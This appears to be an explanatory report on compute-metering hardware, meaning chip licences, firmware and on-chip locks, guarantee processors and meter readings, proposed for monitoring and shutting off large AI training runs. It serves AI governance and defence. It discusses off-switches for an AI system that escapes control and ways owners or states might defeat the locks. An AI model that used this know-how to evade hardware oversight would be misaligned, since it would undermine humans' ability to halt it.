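# Compute-metering hardware as a way to monitor, approve and shut off large AI training runs

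## What compute-metering hardware is and where the idea came from

Compute-metering hardware is a proposed kind of AI chip that works only while an outside party keeps sending it permission. For example, a company might install a chip in a data centre with permission for one week of work, which the chip counts down as it runs. If new permission arrives before the week is out, the chip keeps working without interruption. If none arrives, it goes idle or drops to a small fraction of its speed. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. If they all worked this way, whoever sends the permissions could see roughly how much computing is going on, refuse to supply a project, or halt one already running by not renewing its permission.

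Nobody is known to run AI chips under such a regime today. There are a few designs and policy proposals, most of them from 2024 onwards. Some commercial chips also have security features that a working version could build on.

A chip licence is a short digital message that permits one chip to do a stated amount of work. A chip's allowance is the work it may still do under the licences it has received. A lapse occurs when the allowance runs out and the chip has no new licence. The key-holder is the party that issues the licences, using a secret key to make them. It might be a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments.

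### Why chips, and how a chip checks a permission

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor suited to the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The most common type is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), a kind of chip first made to draw video games. Engineers wire thousands of these chips into a cluster so that the chips can exchange partial results quickly. A training run is the continuous computation, often months long, that a cluster does to produce or improve an AI model.

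The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Laws already use this measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

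A run of that size needs a cluster. An Nvidia H100, a standard accelerator of the past few years, can do about 10^15 operations a second on paper. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip would need about 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need 29 days. Frontier developers go well beyond this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical frontier cluster at more than 100,000 H100s and reports that the computation in the largest runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

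Chips are attractive to a regulator because large training runs need so many of them. A hundred thousand accelerators are much harder to move across a border than training data and algorithms, which fit on a memory stick. Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that the fabrication requires. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave phones, cars and nearly all other electronics unaffected. As long as production stays this concentrated, a requirement on two or three companies could in principle reach almost every large training run in the world.

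Only the key-holder must be able to create the permission, and any chip must be able to check it. Digital signatures meet both requirements and already protect most software updates. The key-holder picks a very large secret number, the signing key, and computes a public key from it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses an elliptic-curve scheme in its main design. In this scheme, the public key is a point Q = d × G, where d is the signing key and G is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve. Computing Q from d takes an instant, but an ordinary computer would need an impossibly long time to recover d from Q.

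To issue a licence, the key-holder combines d with the text of a message, such as "this chip may run for 10^15 clock cycles", to produce a signature. The chip holds only Q. It runs a calculation on Q, the message and the signature that succeeds only if the signer had d and the message has not changed since. A thief who takes the chip apart therefore finds no secret that would let him forge licences.

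Signatures alone don't stop someone from reusing a genuine licence, so every serious design also ties each licence to one chip and one use. A large quantum computer might recover the private key d from the public key Q, so Petrie would mix several kinds of cryptography on the same chip. The system also still depends on a secret, now held by the key-holder, and anyone who steals that key can issue unlimited licences to every chip that accepts its signatures.

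### From a forum post to a research programme

*Crypto-fed Computation*, a post by Anthony Aguirre on the forum LessWrong, is an early and unusually plain statement of the idea. It seems to date from 2022, since a comment on it links to a cryptography paper from that year. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. He proposed locks inside high-powered chips "such that the computational cores require a steady stream of cryptographic keys" to keep working, and he named three uses for them.

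Monitoring requires almost nothing extra. Whoever supplies the keys knows how many went out and to which chips, and each key stands for an amount of computation. This tells the supplier only how much computation the keys cover. Aguirre noted that chips could be required to include other facts in their requests, provided that nobody can fake those facts.

The second use is control. Where the law regulates large computations, a big project would need an outside agent's consent throughout the run, not just at the start. A regulator that approved a six-month run and changed its mind in the third month could stop the run by not renewing its approval, without having to win a court order and send someone to the building.

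The hardware's resting state matters most for Aguirre's third use, the off-switch. In his scheme the hardware is idle by default, whereas a conventional off-switch needs somebody to press it and a signal that gets through. If a developer lost control of an AI system, the system could not keep running on those chips unless it also captured the source of the keys. That condition is important because the switch's independence depends on the key-holder's.

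Aguirre said that the field was outside his expertise, sketched a few technical schemes for others to improve, and asked readers to point out any "showstoppers". He also recognized that no buyer wants a more expensive chip that lets strangers monitor and stop it, and that anyone with bad intentions could keep using chips without locks.

US export policy then prompted more work on the idea. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it asked the public for technical ways to support such rules. On 8 January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on this subject by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance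 data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and, where the rules called for one, an "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Early the same year Gabriel Kulp and others at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Their version, as Ansari describes it, would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired.

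Aguirre was thinking about regulating large computations and about AI systems that escape human control. The purpose had shifted somewhat by the time Aarne, Fist and Withers presented export enforcement as the promising near-term application, with international agreements on AI training to come later. The same circuit can disable smuggled chips and stop an AI system that is out of control, but the two uses face different opponents and need different levels of security.

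James Petrie then designed a minimal version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), he called the mechanism "offline licensing" and credited it to the CNAS and RAND teams. His 2025 paper described a design for new chips, with the lock built into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip.

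A more ambitious programme, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, came between the two. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Interim Report* in August 2024; two of the four authors worked at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the accelerator and checks what it does against rules that can change later without new hardware. A spent licence is then only one of many possible grounds for refusing a computation. *Memo* (2024), a call to funders and engineers published the same month, lists others, including caps on a training run's total FLOP and dataset size, and compulsory safety tests built into large runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025) turned to international security, where they expected the technology to have its most distinctive advantages, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the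 final part of a series that ARIA commissioned.

Most of the published confidence that the hardware can be built comes from people who are proposing to build it, and the same few appear throughout this history. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and much of FlexHEG. Petrie wrote or co-wrote nearly every detailed design, and by 2025 was affiliated with Aguirre's institute. New fields often start this way, and there is nothing improper in it.

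### What it is easily confused with

AI companies can already stop their own systems by cancelling the job or cutting the power, but only if the operator is willing to act and still controls the machines. A chip licence requires neither, because the work stops unless the key-holder acts. Petrie calls his circuit a "deadman's switch" because it stops the chips by default. There is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The key-holder need not be a government, and Aguirre thought the scheme would work equally well inside one organisation, with a security team supplying keys to a research team.

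The word "licence" causes more confusion. An export licence is a government's permission to ship goods to a buyer abroad. Under the 2026 US rules, the government reviews applications to export certain advanced chips to China or Macau case by case, rather than with a presumption of denial, if the exporter makes a set of certifications. One of these, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), is that the same product is commercially available in the United States. All of this happens before the chip is shipped. The government has little control afterwards. According to GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, control over who uses a physical chip extends only to the first sale.

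The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese entities buy just under a million of Nvidia's H200 accelerators. It warns that the policy's effect will depend on audits in a country where US leverage is limited. A chip licence would also act after the sale. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested tying such licences to export controls, so that a chip sold on stated terms keeps running only while the buyer honours those terms.

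Of the three, location verification is the most similar to compute metering and has the most political momentum. It is the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. O'Gara and colleagues rightly treat this and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. A chip can report its position from a forbidden country while still computing at full speed, and a metered chip can stop on schedule without anyone knowing where it is. A regime could combine the two by refusing licences to chips that fail the location check, but a law that requires only the check doesn't provide a way to meter computation or shut chips off.

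### What exists and what is only designed

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the published proposals in April 2026 and sorted 20 governance mechanisms by readiness. His scale has four steps. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" calls for engineering effort but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to being built. The ratings that matter most for compute metering are these:

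| Mechanism | Rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Companies already collect them; privately owned clusters fall outside |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | In force |
| Location tracking by signal timing | Near-term | The H100 has secure features that could support it |
| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D | Counters exist, but for debugging |
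| Off-switch in the hardware | Requires R&D | Detailed circuit designs on paper |
| Training runs that several parties must jointly sign | Speculative | No prototype |

Ansari calls the pattern a "structural mismatch" because the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Most of the deployable tools for monitoring computation depend on cooperation, such as a cloud company handing over its records. The EU, US and UK approaches he examined all rely on developers' self-reported figures. Rival states would want evidence that holds up against a party with every resource and motive to cheat, and on-chip metering is one of the few proposals that aims to provide it.

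These ratings are one author's reading of public documents, so they would not cover a chipmaker's unpublished prototype. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. The ratings can be consistent with the CNAS report, which held that much of the required functionality is already on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. The H100, for example, checks that its firmware is genuine before it starts and counts its own operations, and Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But there is still no version of these parts that works when an owner has the chip in a laboratory and is trying to defeat them. Aarne, Fist and Withers said in the CNAS report that the existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it in that setting.

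Development has so far been slower than forecast. In 2024 Petrie thought a firmware proof of concept might take three months and deployment within a year was possible in the best case. The FlexHEG memo expressed hope for "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still listed metering, off-switches and FlexHEG among the mechanisms without working prototypes. Some of this delay is due more to a lack of orders and money than to technical obstacles. In December 2024 CNAS was still urging the US government to fund the research and give chip firms a commercial reason to do it.

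The CNAS report estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardened version, and Ansari cites it for a further four years before enough of the world's chips would carry the hardware. If work had begun in earnest in April 2026, wide coverage would arrive between late 2031 and 2034. The approach depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari worries that this may not last much longer than that.

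## Designing the lock and the licence

Every lock has three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues call licences, meters and throttling actions. The meter counts the chip's work, and the throttling action slows or stops the chip once it has done all the work its licence allows. Throttling can affect the whole chip or one capability, such as moving data to and from memory. The published designs differ mostly in where they put these parts. A firmware lock could be added to chips that owners already have, while a lock built into the circuits is harder to tamper with but requires a new generation of chips.

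### Tokens, messages and one-time keys

*Crypto-fed Computation* begins with requirements for the lock. The cryptography should withstand quantum computers. Bypassing the lock should require changes so drastic that they amount to remanufacturing the chip. The chip must be able to request more keys, and nobody should be able to fake a request to get keys for someone else. The lock should also add little overhead. Aguirre then sketches three ways to meet these requirements.

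In the token scheme, a group of chips owns a cryptocurrency wallet containing tokens called COMPUTE. To do N operations, a chip must send M tokens to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. The chip's circuitry fixes the ratio between N and M. Suppose one token allows 10^18 operations. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would spend a token about every 42 minutes, or about 35 a day. The chips stop when the wallet is empty, so the key-holder keeps them running by topping it up.

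Existing blockchains could handle the payments, and their public ledgers would let an inspector see how much computing a wallet had paid for, even if someone else controlled the supply of tokens. But the chip must verify that the tokens have left the wallet, and Aguirre was unsure how reliably hardware could do this. A chip with no network connection can't check a blockchain, so someone would have to bring it a confirmation it could authenticate, which already requires signed messages. One commenter objected that any "AI safety coin" would attract a scam. Aguirre replied that the token was there to provide a public record and that trading it was unimportant.

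The message scheme pairs each chip, or a group of chips, with a separate hardware controller. The chip and controller each have a secret key that exists nowhere else, and they exchange public keys during set-up. The chip then sends signed requests to do N more operations, and the controller can return signed permission. The technology is conventional and needs no internet connection if the controller is in the same building. Aguirre worried about the communication software on the chip, which would have to be provably secure against tampering. The scheme also leaves secrets inside hardware that the owner physically possesses, which later designs mostly avoid.

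In the one-time-key scheme, the manufacturer gives each chip a lifetime's supply of locked permissions. It picks a long random text and a set of random numbers, which are the keys, then combines the text with each key and runs the result through a hash function such as SHA-256. A hash function turns any input into a short output, 256 bits for SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the input from a good hash function's output. The chip stores the text and the outputs, while the key-holder keeps the keys. When the chip receives a key, it repeats the calculation. If the result matches a stored output, the chip may do the additional amount of work assigned to that output, and it permanently erases the output.

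This needs little storage, since one key a week for five years means 260 outputs of 32 bytes each, a little over 8 kB. However, chips made from the same template are identical, so the manufacturer would have to write a different set of outputs into each one afterwards. The fixed number of outputs also limits how much work a chip can ever do. Aguirre accepted this loss of flexibility and thought the scheme's simplicity might make up for it. The chip would still need a separate channel for requesting its next key.

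Another commenter on *Crypto-fed Computation* pointed out that cryptographers had already proposed this use for "k-time programs", which their holder can run at most k times. Software can't impose such a limit by itself, because the holder can copy the file and start again, so some physical component has to count the runs or be used up by them. The fixed stock of keys works the same way, with k equal to the number of unused keys. The commenter linked to a cryptography paper but didn't believe its suggestion of using polymers as the physical component.

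Aguirre also combined all three schemes. The chip spends tokens and sends its controller a record of the payment. The controller checks the blockchain and returns a signed message containing one-time keys. He called the combination strong and redundant, though somewhat complex. He gave no circuit, cost or schedule for any of his schemes, and his open questions included how expensive and difficult it would be to add such a scheme to a real chip.

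### A licence check in firmware

Petrie's 2024 firmware design is much more specific. His licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and its own serial number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose this unit because it closely tracks the time a chip is in use and every AI chip can count it.

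His example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at an assumed 1.7 GHz (1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second) would use that up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. Ten thousand such chips would need roughly 1,500 licences a day, which an ordinary server could sign in seconds.

The chip first goes through secure boot, a common routine that starts firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. The licensing part of the firmware then works as follows:

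1. The chip looks for a licence in the memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. A valid licence must have this chip's ID, a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before, and a sensible allowance (not a negative number, for example). Its signature must also match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
2. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports this and does no computing until one arrives.
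3. If there is one, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

An owner could load several licences at once to avoid interruptions. To prevent stockpiling, a regulator could issue more only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones.

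The rising serial number stops an owner from using a licence twice, but only if the chip keeps a reliable, permanent record of the last number. Petrie suggests the same kind of one-way counter that stops chips from returning to old firmware. Such a counter uses write-once memory, and he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If 100 bits were free and each licence used one, 6.8-day licences would last 680 days. Covering five years would require licences of about 18 days. If a chip lacks suitable memory, Petrie would have it generate a request containing a new random number each time it starts, and the regulator would sign that request.

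Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with protection against reverting to older versions, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily alter. He gives medium importance to signed reports from the chip about its own state, multiple meters that check each other, and packaging that reveals or resists tampering. He inferred from Nvidia's public description of the H100 that it has both of the highly important features, but he couldn't tell how much of its secure memory was free.

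The main attraction of this design is that it could work on chips customers have already bought. Petrie thought it was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, since those had to distinguish mining from other work and a licence check doesn't. The licence format and the approval office could also stay the same when better hardware arrived.

The design has some practical drawbacks. A chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when it powers off, so restarting halfway through a 6.8-day licence wastes 3.4 days of permission and one of the scarce memory bits. Outsiders can't develop the system without the chipmaker, because secure boot rejects firmware that the chipmaker hasn't signed. The chipmaker must also test every firmware release carefully, since a flaw can persist on any chip that hasn't moved to a later release.

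### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock can fail at a single point. In 2025 Petrie proposed building the lock into the circuits of new chips and repeating it thousands of times. Each copy, which he calls a security block, takes over a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has an allowance.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block uses a small noise-generating circuit to produce a random 128-bit number, its challenge, which the chip's owner sends to the key-holder. If the key-holder approves, it returns a licence that is valid only for that challenge. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and increases its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it carries out. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working, and any computation that depends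 on it goes wrong.

The random challenge removes the need to remember old licences. Since each licence answers one challenge from one block, it is useless anywhere else. Accidental repeats aren't a realistic problem. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, receiving two licences a day for five years, would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. The probability that a new challenge matches any earlier one would be about 10^-25. (Petrie's footnote assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, but his total is only correct for 10,000.)

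Starting at zero makes each block a deadman's switch, so an owner can't keep the chips running by cutting them off from the key-holder. But honest owners' chips would also stop if communications were down for longer than their allowance lasted, and would be permanently useless if the key-holder lost every copy of the signing key. Petrie recommends backups of the key in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices.

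Restarting after a power cut is also harder than with the firmware design. Every block comes back with an allowance of zero and a new challenge, so saved licences no longer work and the whole cluster has to wait for the key-holder to reply. Firmware-locked chips could restart with licences already in memory.

Petrie bases his size estimate on published circuits. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 4 × 10^8 transistors, about 0.5% of the 8 × 10^10 on an H100.

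Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight limit once designers add the protections that smartcards and payment terminals have needed. But even if those protections tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take only 1.5% of the chip, so silicon area is unlikely to make this design impractical.

Communication is a larger burden. Ten thousand challenges of 16 bytes each come to 160 kB per chip at every renewal, or 1.6 GB for a cluster of 10,000 chips. Petrie gives about 10 kB per chip, which is closer to what a thousand blocks would need. Even 1.6 GB would fit on a memory stick, so a data centre without an internet connection could manage it, though Petrie acknowledges that such sites might worry about secret information leaving with the challenges. With a million chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day, the key-holder would also need to produce about 230,000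 signatures every second. Fewer blocks or longer licences would reduce this proportionally.

Petrie would put several types of block on each chip, so that a mistake in one type doesn't unlock everything. One alternative has no random number generator and counts its licences in write-once memory, which takes about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Another uses no cryptography. The manufacturer gives each block 10,000 secret bits and shares them with the key-holder, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block's challenge specifies. Every licence reveals part of the secret, so it gradually runs out, like Aguirre's fixed stock of keys. Petrie suggests renewing these blocks' licences monthly rather than daily.

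The more serious obstacles are in chip design and trust. Engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's chip. Since the public key is part of the circuit, nobody can replace it after manufacture. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. Outsiders would also need to inspect the design and take apart a sample of finished chips before they could trust that the blocks do only what they should.

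### A second processor that checks the work

Petrie's licences control only whether a chip may run. To enforce FlexHEG's more complex rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run, something has to examine the computation itself. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.

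In this design, each licence also names the oldest firmware version that the guarantee processor may use. If the processor has an older version, or goes too long without a licence, it stops the accelerator, so an owner can't avoid a new rule by refusing the update. To prevent authorities from imposing ever tighter rules, the design could always let the chip return to a permanently approved basic version, which might limit only the size of clusters. Several parties would have to sign each update.

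*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to check whether developers are following a rule. The processor could keep detailed logs for human auditors, but this takes skilled staff and exposes trade secrets. It could classify work automatically from signs such as power use and communication patterns, but this would sometimes flag legitimate work, and the developer might not want to reveal that work to show it was allowed. Alternatively, developers could do all their work through a software framework that leaves out forbidden operations.

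The most thorough method requires developers to declare every operation and data transfer. The guarantee processor then recalculates a random sample to check the declarations. To repeat the work of just one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the records would grow by 10 kB a second per accelerator. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore generate 1 GB a second, too much for each processor to keep a full copy for long. The processors would have to divide the checking among themselves, in a way that depends on the rule.

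The guarantee processor would be hardest to tamper with on the accelerator chip itself, but the chipmaker would have to design it in. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is a promising alternative, because it already handles traffic between servers, and companies other than the chipmaker can make replacements. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier between customers. A standard server-management module would be even easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so its readings would be less trustworthy.

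With a separate guarantee processor, outsiders don't have to understand or trust the accelerator's internal design. They still have to trust the guarantee processor, so its designers want to publish all of its plans and code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the project's overview paper, recommends building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing security-processor designs. For greater assurance, three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and act on a majority vote.

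The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it, much as seals do on nuclear material. A tamper-responsive one has sensors that detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator. The responsive version is necessary if nobody can inspect the site or if misuse must be impossible from the start, but a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

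Cooling is a problem for both versions. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip cooled through 2 cm of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack would be easier to cool and quicker to develop, but accelerators often fail, and technicians couldn't replace one without opening the enclosure.

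### Cost, delay and what people have built

The estimates below come almost entirely from people proposing the designs. All of these designs could work without an internet connection.

| Design | Estimated overhead | How it works offline | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | No new circuits | Owner submits chip IDs and loads licence files | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version, 12 to deploy in the best case | Petrie |
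| Embedded blocks | About 0.5% of the chip | Owner carries challenges out and licences back | "Years" to design and manufacture, then longer to replace older chips | Petrie |
| Guarantee processor in new chips | About 3% of computing power to encrypt the fast links between accelerators | Owner loads licences and updates | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI | Petrie and Aarne |

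Petrie's 12 months end when the firmware becomes available for new and existing chips, while Petrie and Aarne's longer period ends when chips without the hardware are no longer useful for developing leading models. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the main accelerator designs, then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace older ones, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. If a manufacturer began in October 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would remain important for longer.

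Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They estimated that new chips couldn't be ready by then, so they focused largely on parts that could be added to existing machines. O'Gara and colleagues also found such additions especially valuable, because the number of chips without locks grows every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international means of pausing AI development, likewise describes hardware enforcement as more robust but slower to deploy.

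The 3% overhead is calculated from the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, which moves about 900 GB a second on an H100. Encrypting and authenticating each byte takes around 75 operations, so NVLink encryption would require 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, out of the chip's 1.98 × 10^15. Encrypting all traffic to memory would take about 11% of that capacity, while encrypting only the slower connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would regard a cost increase of 1–2% as significant in normal conditions, or perhaps 5% if regulation required the hardware. NVLink encryption might therefore be acceptable under a legal requirement, but memory encryption probably wouldn't be without strong political support or more efficient circuits. Ansari regards it as an open question how much passing all traffic through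 another processor would reduce performance. These estimates don't settle that question, because they aren't measurements from a working cluster.

Some related technology exists. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, a pay-to-unlock scheme, as a precedent. The scheme shows that customers can use a chip licence in normal business, although Intel only has to worry about people avoiding a fee. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. The 2024 FlexHEG report also described an effort to build a demonstration unit from standard parts for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, but said the unit wouldn't meet all the security requirements. Neither FlexHEG description shows that a licence lock works on a data-centre accelerator.

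According to Petrie and Aarne, two other companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using security features in existing processors to produce trustworthy records of how a developer trained a model. These records can give an auditor evidence, but they can't stop a developer from running different software that doesn't produce them.

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents*, published in August 2026, extends the licence lock to AI agents already in use. Authorities would periodically sign a licence online, and the accelerator would then enforce the licence's budget offline each time the model ran. The paper maps its model onto proposed hardware mechanisms and doesn't report a test of a finished lock.

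### Who the lock has to withstand

Chip security usually protects owners from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that in a licensing regime the owner may be the attacker. Physical possession gives an owner a large advantage, because they can study the chip in private for as long as necessary and practise on spare ones. No published design is guaranteed to stop every such owner, so it matters which attackers each design is meant to stop.

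Petrie makes the most modest claim for his firmware design. He says it isn't fully secure against physical attacks, though these could be expensive and difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The embedded blocks are meant to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is to stop a government that has the chips and doesn't mind being discovered.

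FlexHEG's designers also want it to withstand governments, but they have become less confident that today's enclosures can. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best ones. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at an unknown cost per device.

The effort needed to open each lock matters because training a leading model requires so many chips. If opening one lock took a specialist laboratory a week, opening ten thousand would take it about 190 years, so even an imperfect lock could prevent a large training run. This argument fails if a method discovered on one chip works easily on all the others, as is often the case with software flaws. A weakness introduced during design or manufacture could also affect an entire production run. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through such weaknesses than through attacks on individual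 chips.

Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Breaking it should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find. He prefers the enclosed guarantee processor for international agreements, because designers can concentrate their defences in one place. Petrie's blocks avoid depending on a single barrier, but each has to be small. The choice partly depends on whether inspectors can visit, because tamper evidence does little good if a government has expelled them and no longer cares about being caught.

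Neither of Petrie's papers reports a test in which outsiders attacked a finished lock. Petrie wanted independent experts to do this before deployment, because chipmakers have reasons to keep costs and disruption low. He also suggested paying researchers who found flaws, perhaps through DARPA, the US military's research agency. Secure enclosures have been tested more. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four security devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. All four protect small processors that produce far less heat than an AI accelerator, so an enclosure adapted for accelerators would need its own testing.

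## Reading the meter: what the regulator can and cannot see

A key-holder that issues chip licences builds up a record of computing. In Petrie's firmware design, each entry would contain a chip's ID, the licence's serial number, the number of clock cycles it allows, and the time the key-holder signed it. Rules on AI training usually concern the number of operations that went into one model. To work out that number from the record, a regulator has to convert cycles into FLOP, find out which chips worked together, and establish that they were training a model. The licences help mainly with converting cycles into FLOP.

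### From licences to FLOP

An owner may not use all the work that a licence allows, so the regulator needs a meter reading to learn what the chip did. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that generates its own key pair, keeps the private key in a security module and shares the public key before any measuring starts. The chip then signs each reading, so the regulator can check which chip it came from.

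The signature doesn't prove that the count was right. Users can reset the debugging counters on today's chips at any time. A regulator would need counters that reset only at set times, such as a licence renewal, and that keep their values when the power goes off. Permanent memory is slow to write and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor (a small store of charge) to power one last save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and remove most of an hour's work from the record each time.

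An illustrative run on 100,000 accelerators, each doing an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. At 1.7 GHz, the clock speed in Petrie's example, each chip would run through about 2.1 × 10^16 cycles in that time. If each licence allows 10^15 cycles, the key-holder would have to issue 22 to every chip, or 2.2 million in all.

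The regulator has to do this calculation backwards. It knows the number of chips and cycles, but it has to assume how much useful work the chips did in each cycle. Suppose that each chip could do 10^15 operations a second at full speed. The example then has a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumed utilisation | Useful FLOP per second, per chip | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Total after 145 days |
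|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 × 10^14 | 193 days | 3.75 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 4 × 10^14 | 145 days | 5 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^14 | 116 days | 6.25 × 10^26 |

After 145 days, a clock-cycle meter gives the same reading in all three cases. As long as the clock speed stays constant, the clock ticks just as often when the arithmetic units are waiting for data as when they are multiplying. If a rule applied above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same licence record would be consistent with a run 25% below the threshold or 25% above it.

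The cycle count does set an upper limit on the operations a run could have used. At full speed for 145 days, these chips could do 1.25 × 10^27 operations. That is two and a half times the true figure, but a regulator could still clear small projects from cycle counts alone and ask for better evidence only when the upper limit exceeded the threshold. The limit also depends on the number format, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A regulator that assumed 16-bit numbers for an 8-bit run would set the limit at about half its proper value.

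### What other meters would add

O'Gara and colleagues list several other things a chip could meter and the kind of work each one indicates. The gaps and costs in the table are rough engineering judgements.

| Unit | What it points to, from O'Gara and colleagues | Main gap | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Use of the hardware | Same count for busy and waiting chips | Low, since every chip has a clock |
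| Energy | Use of the hardware | Operations per joule vary with the chip and the task | Low, but the sensor needs protection |
| Floating-point and integer operations | Multiplying large grids of numbers | No information about the purpose | High, with counters in many circuits and rules for each number format |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling a model's parameters, intermediate results and training data | Depends on how well the software reuses data | Moderate |
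| Data moved between chips | Training or running a model across several chips | Weak guide to the amount of computing | Moderate on each chip, but useful only with a map of the network |
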